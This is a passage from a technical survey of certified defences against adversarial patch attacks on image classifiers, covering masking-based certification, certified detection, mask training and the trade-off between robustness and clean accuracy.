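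The defence loses so little clean accuracy because an unpatched image usually gets the same label under all 36 masks. The proof has a stricter condition, which is that the network must label the image correctly under every pair of masks. By the formulas above, hiding a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 photograph takes masks of 64 × 64 pixels, so two of them can hide 16% of the picture, eight times the area of the patch. More than a fifth of the photographs are labelled correctly but get no certificate, because some pair of masks leads to a wrong answer.

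The proof works for any network that meets its condition, but a network that wasn't trained on images with blanked-out squares rarely will. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a 50-layer traffic-sign network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%.

### Making the defence faster

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network for every masked image. The PatchCURE defence of Xiang and colleagues runs the first part of the network only once. This part uses small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only some of its outputs. PatchCURE then masks these outputs instead of the pixels, and reruns only the rest of the network for each mask or pair of masks. Splitting the network later leaves less computation to repeat.

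This table compares the defences on ImageNet with a 2% patch, all on the same graphics card:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, split after the last layer | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
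| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper, which used a network pretrained on more images.

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as an undefended transformer, but its certified accuracy is 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's. The small receptive fields explain much of the gap. In this version, the transformer processes the image in seven separate strips, each 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch that isn't aligned with the strips affects two of them, so each mask has to remove two strips, and a pair of masks can remove four of the seven. Splitting the network earlier hardly helps as long as the strips stay this wide. With smaller receptive fields and a split before the first layer, PatchCURE reached 61.6% certified accuracy but was as slow as PatchCleanser.

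A simpler way to save time is to use fewer masks, which then have to be larger. In the original PatchCleanser experiments, this cut the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the second round of masking. They arrange the masks so that at least k of them hide each possible patch. If all the predictions agree, the program outputs that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it outputs that one, and otherwise it outputs the most common label. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

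However, the theorems in the paper prove only that the masks hide the patch often enough, not that the voting rule then gives the right answer. The rule can fail. Suppose k is 6 and the classifier outputs "stop sign" for all six masks that hide the patch. It also outputs "stop sign" for a seventh mask that hides most of the patch, and "speed limit" for all the others. No label appears exactly six times, so the program outputs "speed limit". The 75.5% is therefore not certified accuracy in the sense of a proved lower bound.

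CertMask needs many more masks than PatchCleanser in these experiments. Its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. With 48 × 48 masks, a 32 × 32 patch and k = 6, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for CertMask. PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions for a typical clean image and 666 at most.

### Larger patches, other shapes and several patches

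A certificate holds only for the patches the defender assumed. If the real patch is larger, it may not fit under any mask. A defender can assume a larger patch to be safe, but the masks then have to grow too. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 46.1% for patches of 64 × 64 pixels to 20.5% for 112 × 112, a quarter of the image. Voting on bands has a hard limit on patch size. On a 32 × 32 image with 4-pixel bands, a patch 13 pixels wide touches 16 bands, so the vote has to be unanimous, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the image against a wider patch.

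The shape of a patch matters as well as its size. Eyeglass frames, for instance, cover little of a photograph but don't fit into a small square. Xiang and colleagues showed that masks based on six rectangles, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, can hide every rectangle that covers up to 1% of a 224 × 224 image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all of these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against a square of the same area.

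Against two patches, the program uses combinations of two masks in each round, so the network has to classify the image correctly under any four masks. With 36 masks, certifying one image takes about 67,000 predictions, a hundred times as many as for a single patch. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

A patch certificate also does not protect against faint changes to the whole image. Under an L∞ attack, which can affect every band at once, Levine and Feizi's band-voting network was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

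### Images that arrive without a label

PatchCleanser's check starts from an unpatched image with a known label. In use, a classifier receives pictures that have no label and may already contain a patch. The 62.1% is therefore an estimate of how often the defence would be right under the worst attack on similar pictures, and users can't tell from it whether the answer for a particular picture is reliable.

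The program can run the same check on a new picture by using the network's own answer in place of the true label. But Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the check always fails after a successful attack on a certified image. Suppose a patch has changed the network's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The mask that hides the patch brings back "stop sign", so the masked predictions don't all match "speed limit", and the check fails. PatchCleanser would still output the right label, but couldn't confirm that it was right.

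MRCert solves this by using more masks and treating the two kinds of picture differently:

1. If the predictions under every pair of masks match the answer for the unmasked picture, the program outputs that answer. It issues a certificate if this is also true for every set of three masks.
2. Otherwise, the program looks for a mask whose prediction stays the same after it adds any two further masks. This suggests that the first mask hides a patch, so the program outputs its label. It issues a certificate if the prediction also survives any three further masks.

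If neither step gives an answer, the program makes its best guess without a certificate.

A certificate for a picture guarantees that the defence gives the same label to every picture that differs from it by a single patch. If an attacker has added at most one patch, the original picture is among these, so the attack has not changed the label. The label may still be wrong, because the defence can mislabel the original too.

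Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Among the photographs on which the attack fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly classified and certified 35.1%, while PatchCURE, which uses the older check, certified none. For 32 × 32 patches, which cover 2% of the picture, MRCert's figure was 24.8%.

The extra masks make it harder to certify clean images. MRCert certified 57.8% of them against 16 × 16 patches and 39.5% against 32 × 32 patches, while PatchCURE certified 63.5% and 53.4%. Both had a clean accuracy of about 81%.

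Voting defences can also certify patched pictures, because a large lead may remain after the attack. In the example with 32 bands, a 5 × 5 patch can reduce the lead by 16, and the patched picture then needs a lead of at least 16 for its own certificate, so only a unanimous vote on the original picture guarantees that certificate. MRCert has higher clean accuracy than the voting defence in the comparison, which reached only 71.4%.

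### Raising an alarm instead

The defences described so far try to recover the right label. Raising an alarm when a patch may be present is easier, and researchers call this certified detection. A defence called Minority Reports classifies the picture under each mask and raises an alarm if the predictions disagree. If the network labels a clean image correctly under every mask, a patch can't change its prediction unnoticed, because the network still gives the true label under the mask that hides the patch.

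This condition involves only single masks, so more images meet it. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Minority Reports guarantees detection for 74.3% of images, while PatchCleanser guarantees recovery for 62.1%. (CertMask's 75.5% is close to the detection figure, perhaps because its check also uses only single masks.) But Minority Reports also raises false alarms on some clean images. When these are counted as errors, its clean accuracy is also 74.3%, about ten points below PatchCleanser's. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted Minority Reports to reach 84% clean accuracy, it guaranteed detection for only about 60% of images.

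Whether an alarm is enough depends on what happens after it goes off. A guard at a security checkpoint can take a second look, but a driverless car has no driver to do the same, and an attacker who wants to stop the car may need only a patch that sets off the alarm.

Even a detector with a proof misses some attacks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that the leading detectors give no guarantee for about one in four ImageNet images, often because the network gets the clean image wrong under at least one mask. Suppose masking part of a cliff warning sign makes the network output "no speed limit". An attacker can put a patch over that part and design it so that the other predictions also become "no speed limit". The detector then raises no alarm because all the predictions agree.

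The HiCert detector also raises an alarm if any masked prediction has low confidence. In the example, one mask hides the patch, so the network gives the same wrong answer, with the same confidence, as it does when that mask is applied to the clean image. If that confidence is low, the alarm goes off whatever the patch shows. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 points with HiCert, compared with 9.1 points with an earlier detector. However, HiCert raises a false alarm whenever the network is unsure about a masked version of a harmless picture.

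## Training classifiers so that the proof succeeds

PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, and a network trained without masked images often fails this test. Researchers therefore train networks to recognise partly hidden objects, which lets PatchCleanser certify more images without changing the defence or its proof.

### A search through a short list

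Training against patches means searching through more patterns than any computer could list. Training for the proof involves no patterns, because a mask replaces whatever the attacker drew with a blank square. Write M for the mask set, and let each mask m hold 0 inside its square and 1 everywhere else. The objective is then

min over w of E [ max over m₁, m₂ in M of L(f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂; w), y) ]

A set of 36 masks gives 666 combinations, counting single masks, so a program can find the highest loss exactly by trying them all. PGD can't guarantee finding the highest loss for patches. If the highest of the 666 losses is below 0.693, the network labels the image correctly under every combination, and the image has a certificate. Training can only aim for this on the training images, so each test image still needs its own check.

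The condition is strict because a single mistake leaves an image without a certificate. Suppose a network mislabels one masked picture in a thousand. If these mistakes fell at random, the chance that it labelled all 666 masked versions of an image correctly would be 0.999⁶⁶⁶, or about 51%, so almost half of the images would have no certificate. Real mistakes probably cluster on difficult images, so fewer images would be affected, but high average accuracy on masked pictures is still not enough.

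### Random masks

The simplest training method is Cutout, which blanks out a randomly placed square in each training image. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) wanted to raise ordinary accuracy by making networks use the whole image instead of a few key features. On CIFAR-10, Cutout reduced the error of an 18-layer network from 4.72% to 3.99%. They first tried covering the features the network responded to most strongly, but random squares worked just as well.

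For PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues blank out two squares of 128 × 128 pixels in each 224 × 224 training image. Each square can hide almost a third of the picture. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this step, for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) and 2.4% on the other datasets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photos of digits from house numbers.

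| Dataset | Convolutional network, no Cutout | With Cutout | Vision transformer, no Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

Cutout raised the defence's clean accuracy in nine of these ten cases and left it unchanged in the other. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the proof will succeed. Without Cutout, the convolutional network labelled 96.6% of unaltered SVHN images correctly but had certificates for fewer than 1%.

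The vision transformers start well ahead, and *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) suggests that this may be because their usual training already includes a form of masking.

### Searching for the most harmful pair

Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained with Cutout still mislabelled some masked pictures that showed enough of the object to recognise it, so they trained on the masks that cause the highest loss. For a patch covering 3% of a 224 × 224 image, the defence can use 36 masks of 69 × 69 pixels or nine masks of 100 × 100.

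Trying every combination of the 36 masks takes 666 forward passes for each training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, chooses one mask at a time:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks and keep the mask with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the other 35 in turn, and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
3. Update the weights on the image with both masks.

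This search takes 36 + 35 = 71 passes, or 17 with the set of nine masks, but it can miss the worst pair. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle by its wheels. Hiding either wheel alone gives a loss of only 0.3, because the other is still visible, while hiding the frame gives 0.6. The search therefore keeps the mask over the frame, and adding a second mask over a wheel might raise the loss to 0.9. It never tests the pair of masks that hides both wheels, which might give a loss of 2.5.

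A third version uses both mask sets. Each large mask covers exactly the same area as four overlapping small masks. The program therefore tries the nine large masks first, then only the four small ones that make up the worst large mask. With the worst small mask in place, it repeats both steps to find a second mask. The search takes 26 passes and produces two training pictures, one with large masks and one with small ones.

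Saha's group compared these methods on a 50-layer convolutional network. The table shows certified accuracy when the defence uses 36 masks, with patches covering 3% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets:

| Masks in training | Search passes per image | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the defence's own sets | 0 | 50.3% | 77.1% | 56.7% |
| Over the area that Grad-CAM marks as important | 4 | 51.1% | 79.6% | 55.8% |
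| Greedy, nine masks | 17 | 55.0% | 84.1% | 64.1% |
| Greedy, both sizes | 26 | 56.6% | 84.3% | 67.5% |
| Greedy, 36 masks | 71 | 57.6% | 84.9% | 69.5% |
| Worst of all pairs, nine masks | 45 | 54.9% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Worst of all pairs, 36 masks | 666 | too costly | 85.1% | 69.3% |

The greedy search does about as well as trying every pair, with roughly a tenth of the computation for 36 masks. Ordinary Cutout, which places squares in arbitrary positions, reached 50.9%, 77.8% and 55.5%, about the same as random pairs from the defence's own sets. The gain therefore comes from choosing harmful masks, and copying the defence's grid adds little by itself. Covering the area that Grad-CAM marks as important helps less than the greedy search. Saha and colleagues suspect that the long edges of the masks also affect the answer, which a map of the unmasked picture can't show.

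The exhaustive search was expected to be close to the best possible method, but on the vision transformer it was sometimes worse than the greedy search. With 36 masks, it led to 89.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.8% for the greedy search, and 70.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.3%. The worst pairs of masks may often hide the whole object and leave the network nothing to learn from, but nobody has tested this explanation, and the convolutional network showed no such drop.

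The size of the training masks also affects certified accuracy. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) found in *OASIC* that a network tuned to one degree of occlusion does best on pictures with a similar degree. The transformer from Saha's group showed the same pattern on ImageNet. When the defence used nine large masks, greedy training on large masks gave 58.3% certified accuracy and training on small ones gave 56.6%. When it used 36 small masks, training on large masks gave 61.2% and training on small ones gave 63.8%.

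### Gains across datasets and networks

The next table compares Cutout with the 26-pass greedy search, and the defence again uses 36 masks. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Patches cover 3% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% on the other datasets.

| Network | Dataset | Clean, Cutout | Clean, greedy | Certified, Cutout | Certified, greedy |
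|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer convolutional | ImageNette | 99.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
| 50-layer convolutional | ImageNet | 81.1% | 80.8% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
| 50-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| 50-layer convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 86.7% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| 50-layer convolutional | SVHN | 95.2% | 95.3% | 55.5% | 67.5% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNette | 99.6% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
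| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 83.1% | 82.0% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 92.4% | 92.1% | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| Vision transformer | SVHN | 97.2% | 97.1% | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNette | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 82.1% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 59.4% |
| ConvNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 82.8% | 87.3% |

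Certified accuracy rises by 0.7 to 12 percentage points in all 13 rows, while clean accuracy never falls by more than 1.1 points. The gains are smaller for smaller patches. For the transformer on ImageNet, the improvement was 4.2 points for a 3% patch, 1.9 for a 2% patch and 0.4 for a 1% patch.

Jacob and colleagues tried both methods on a harder task, in which a network has to list every object in a photograph of an everyday scene. Both raised certified average precision by six to seven points. The greedy search was less than one point ahead of Cutout, so nearly all of the benefit on this task came from training on masked pictures rather than from the choice of masks.

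### Traffic signs

Masks make traffic signs especially hard to classify, because a small symbol in the middle often determines the label. Saxena and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with a five-layer network that had never trained on masked pictures. The error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test got a certificate.

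They train the network with a random pair of the defence's own 36 masks on every image. The program draws one mask from the whole set. It draws the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre half of the time, and from the whole set otherwise. This second mask is therefore one of the central 16 in 72% of cases, compared with 44% if it were always drawn from the whole set. The program doesn't search for harmful masks.

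| | Five-layer network, ordinary training | Mask pairs | ResNet-50, ordinary training | Mask pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy, with defence | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 76.1% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, with defence | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

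For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, mask training raised certified accuracy by 55 points but lowered the defence's clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Without mask training, the defence made the network perform worse under attack, because the network mislabelled too many masked pictures.

Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. With this sample size, the 60.0% has a margin of error of about two points, and chance differences between training runs could add to that, but neither is likely to explain a gain of 55 points. However, the ordinarily trained networks did not get Cutout, which the defence's usual recipe already includes, so the gain over that recipe may be smaller. On SVHN, where the label also depends on a symbol in the middle of the image, Cutout alone raised a convolutional network from 0.9% to 65.3%. Cutout might achieve much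 of the same gain on traffic signs, and a greedy search might achieve more, but the study tested neither.

An attack aimed at the defended network could push accuracy below 85.7%, because the patches in this test targeted the network without its defence. The attack was also fairly weak. The program computed each patch in 100 steps at one random position, and even the undefended ResNet-50 with ordinary training labelled 76.6% of the patched signs correctly. All the patches were digital, so the study doesn't show how well the defence works against a printed sticker photographed from a moving car.

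### When the patch covers the symbol

Some images can't get a certificate however the network is trained. Suppose images of a 30 and an 80 speed-limit sign differ only in the first digit, and the patch is large enough to cover that digit. An attacker can cover the 3 with a picture of the 8, making the image identical to that of the genuine 80 sign. The classifier must give identical images the same label, so it will be wrong about either the altered 30 sign or the genuine 80 sign, or both. At most one of the two original images can therefore have a certificate, whatever the defence.

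Raising an alarm doesn't help either, because the alarm would also go off for the genuine sign. A person would read the altered sign as 80 too, but the case still counts as a failure in certified accuracy. Saxena's group allowed patches in every position, so their figures include such cases.

The masking proof fails before this limit is reached. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the patch covered 2.4% of the image, but two masks could hide almost 18%. Two masks can therefore hide a symbol that is too large for the patch to cover. The image then has no certificate, even though another defence might be able to protect it. Using more, smaller masks reduces this problem. With the transformer of Saha's group on ImageNet, going from nine masks to 36 raised certified accuracy from 57.7% to 62.3%. But two masks the size of the patch would still hide twice its area, and using masks that small on a 32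 × 32 image with a 5 × 5 patch would require more than 300,000 predictions per image.

A certificate can fail even when the masks hide nothing essential. Saxena and colleagues attribute the errors on speed-limit signs to hidden digits, but after mask training the same network no longer had high error rates when a single mask covered the centre. The visible parts of most signs must have contained enough clues to identify them, which the network had not yet learned to use.

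Small objects cause similar problems in ordinary photographs, because a patch or a mask can hide them completely. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was generally higher for larger objects, ranging from 4% for the class "screen" to 100% for "hamster". Size doesn't explain all of this variation. ImageNet also has a "monitor" class, which a network could easily confuse with "screen" even when nothing is hidden. After mask training, 40% of traffic signs still had no certificate. Nobody has measured how many of these are impossible to protect and how many need only better training or smaller masks.

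## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually label fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. Most measurements of this loss come from training against norm-bounded perturbations, where it is often large. Training against patches has sometimes caused no loss, and comparing the two kinds of training helps explain where the loss comes from.

### The loss in 186 networks

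Papers on robust networks usually give their clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary network, so readers can't see the loss. Bunzel worked it out for all 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, none of them newer than 2024. The comparison uses the best ordinary network on each dataset and, for 184 of the 186, an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture (the type, number and size of its layers). Losses are in percentage points:

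| Dataset and attack | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against matched networks | Loss, exact matches only | Loss against the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

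The gap to the best network is larger because robust networks mostly use architectures that are not the most accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network scores 99.5%, while the typical matched one scores 96.0%. On ImageNet the figures are 91.0% and 83.1%, so about half of the 17.9-point gap is unrelated to robustness. Progress over time explains almost none of the gap, since comparing each robust network with the best ordinary network of its own year changes the averages by at most 0.12 points.

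The matched figures better estimate how much ordinary accuracy adversarial training loses, but 94 of the 184 matches are only approximate. The 17.5-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel gives the most robust CIFAR-100 network a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that its ordinary counterpart scores 95.34%, but that is the counterpart's accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary network of a similar type, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about six points. The average loss of 14.0 points from exact matches avoids this problem, but it is based on only ten networks.

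Other choices make the loss in accuracy look smaller. Bunzel used weights from an older training recipe for many of the ordinary ImageNet networks, although better weights exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data.

Whether robustness is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends partly on how often attacks happen. The average robust ImageNet network correctly labels 73.1% of unaltered images and 46.7% of attacked ones. Its ordinary counterpart correctly labels 81.6% of unaltered images and, in the worst case, no attacked ones. At these rates, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an attacker will choose the most harmful ones, so a robust network may be worthwhile even if attacks are much rarer.

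### Strong and weak features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Like Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, it has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. Here the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and a single kind of attack is enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict.

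The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier does best by using them. Shifting every feature by 0.06 reverses that average, and the ordinary classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. In unaltered data, the strong feature and the weak average disagree in about 5% of examples, and the weak average is nearly always the one that is right. To get above 95%, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of these cases. After the attack, the two disagree in about 95% of examples, and now the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. If it follows the weak features in a share g of all disagreements, then, ignoring the 0.1% of errors in the weak average,

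clean accuracy = 95% + 5% · g

robust accuracy = 95% · (1 − g)

| Share g | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better than these pairs of ordinary and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two comes from the data distribution itself.

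The example changes completely if the attacker has a patch, a case that Tsipras's group did not consider. Let the patch cover only the strong feature, which the attacker can set to any value:

| Classifier uses | Unaltered data | Every feature shifted by 0.06 | Patch over the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

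Covering a few of the weak features with this patch would hardly change their average, so training against it would favour those features. They also give the highest clean accuracy, so robustness would not reduce clean accuracy. In real images, a patch can hide many useful features at once, so it is less clear whether robustness would reduce clean accuracy.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues suspect that real images contain a similar conflict. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST. With more images, adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on MNIST using only the pixels most closely related to the label, and these classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding the other pixels raised clean accuracy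 and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts.

Another explanation is that the networks have too few training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that resisted attacks on nearly all CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of test images. Their work is about robust accuracy, but Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy, even if the extra training examples are all correctly labeled.

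Adding a correct training example can make a model less accurate. Suppose a program predicts a number from two inputs, a and b, and the true rule is that the output equals a. The program fits its examples with the smallest possible weights, so with no relevant examples it sets both weights to 0. After one correct example, in which a = 1, b = 1 and the output is 1, it sets both weights to 0.5. If a and b vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A second example, with a = 1, b = 0 and an output of 1, would give exactly the right rule and reduce the error to zero. Attacked training images might similarly reduce accuracy at first, then stop doing so once there are enough of them.

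On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan's group found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD-trained networks shrinks with more training images. This seems to contradict the experiments by Tsipras's group, but a theoretical result by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan's group cite, could reconcile the two. In Min's model, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing if the attack is weak enough, but it never closes if the attack is stronger.

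Raghunathan and colleagues also used 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They labelled these with an ordinary network, then trained a new network on all the images, both unaltered and attacked. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network trained without the extra images scored 95.2% on clean images, so the loss in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. But the extra images also raised the ordinary network's score to 96.4%, and against this fairer baseline the loss is 4.6 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes the amount of training data, arguing that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images.

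Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, blame the training methods for the loss of accuracy. They found that the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. For SVHN, it was three times the limit after they removed three faulty images.

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An attacker who changes an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct.

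Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. Their distance measurements are weak evidence for this, because the L∞ distance counts only the largest difference, and two photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. A sample from the toy task of Tsipras's group would pass the same test, because any two examples would almost certainly differ by more than 1 in some weak feature, far more than the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang's group point out that the toy task's classes are not truly separated, since its random features have no upper limit. They also acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

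A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one robust network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout scored 96.7% on clean images, so a gap of 2.6 points remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the most robust network more robust but hardly changed its clean accuracy, which stayed nine points below an ordinary network's.

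A shortage of data is hard to distinguish from a poor training method, because both produce networks that do much better on training images than on new ones. One test would be to keep the method fixed and add training images for both the ordinary and the robust network. If the gap in clean accuracy disappeared, the problem was a shortage of data. If a better method closed the gap on a fixed dataset, the data had been sufficient. If robustness and accuracy inherently conflict, neither change should close the gap, and an ordinary network should lose about as much accuracy as a robust one when its training images contain no features that a small change can reverse.

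Tsipras and colleagues say that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. They are answering the objection that people are both accurate and robust, so the two goals do not inherently conflict.

On CIFAR-10, at least, most of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. Larger networks and more training images have raised it from 87.3% for the Mądry group's network to 93.6% for the most robust network in Bunzel's collection. That network is still 1.7 points behind a roughly comparable ordinary network and 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one. Any of the three causes could explain the remaining gap.

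### Choosing a balance with TRADES

With current methods, a developer usually has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. The TRADES loss of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, includes a number that controls this. It starts from a simple sum:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network labels correctly but an attacker can change to a wrong label. TRADES has a separate term for each part:

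min over w of E [ L(f(x; w), y) + β · max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′; w), f(x; w)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the unaltered one. It doesn't use the true label, so it also works on images without labels. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable.

The inner search is PGD with one small change. At the original image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so the program first adds a little random noise. Zhang's group trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β:

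| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off gets steadily worse at higher values. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, but going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0.

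On a larger network, β = 1 gave 11.4% clean error and 39.5% boundary error. Raising β to 6 increased the clean error to 15.1% and reduced the boundary error to 28.3%. TRADES beat PGD training in this comparison, but Rice and colleagues later showed that early stopping gives PGD training much the same advantage.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

A developer can also combine two finished networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities from an ordinary network and a robust one:

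P(label) = (1 − α) · P_ordinary(label) + α · P_robust(label)

The method first replaces the ordinary network's output with a probability of 1 for its top label and 0 for the rest. When the robust network disagrees, its label wins only if it gives that label a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the ordinary network's label, where α is the robust network's weight. This weight is at least one half, because otherwise an attacker who fools the ordinary network could always override the robust one.

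With α = 0.6, this lead must be more than 0.67. For an unaltered photo of a dog, the robust network might give "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.40, while the ordinary network predicts "dog". The mixture then gives "dog" 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 and "cat" 0.30, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake. If an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that the ordinary network predicts "truck", the robust network might still give "cat" 0.80 and "truck" 0.05. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.48 and "truck" 0.43, which keeps the robust network's correct prediction.

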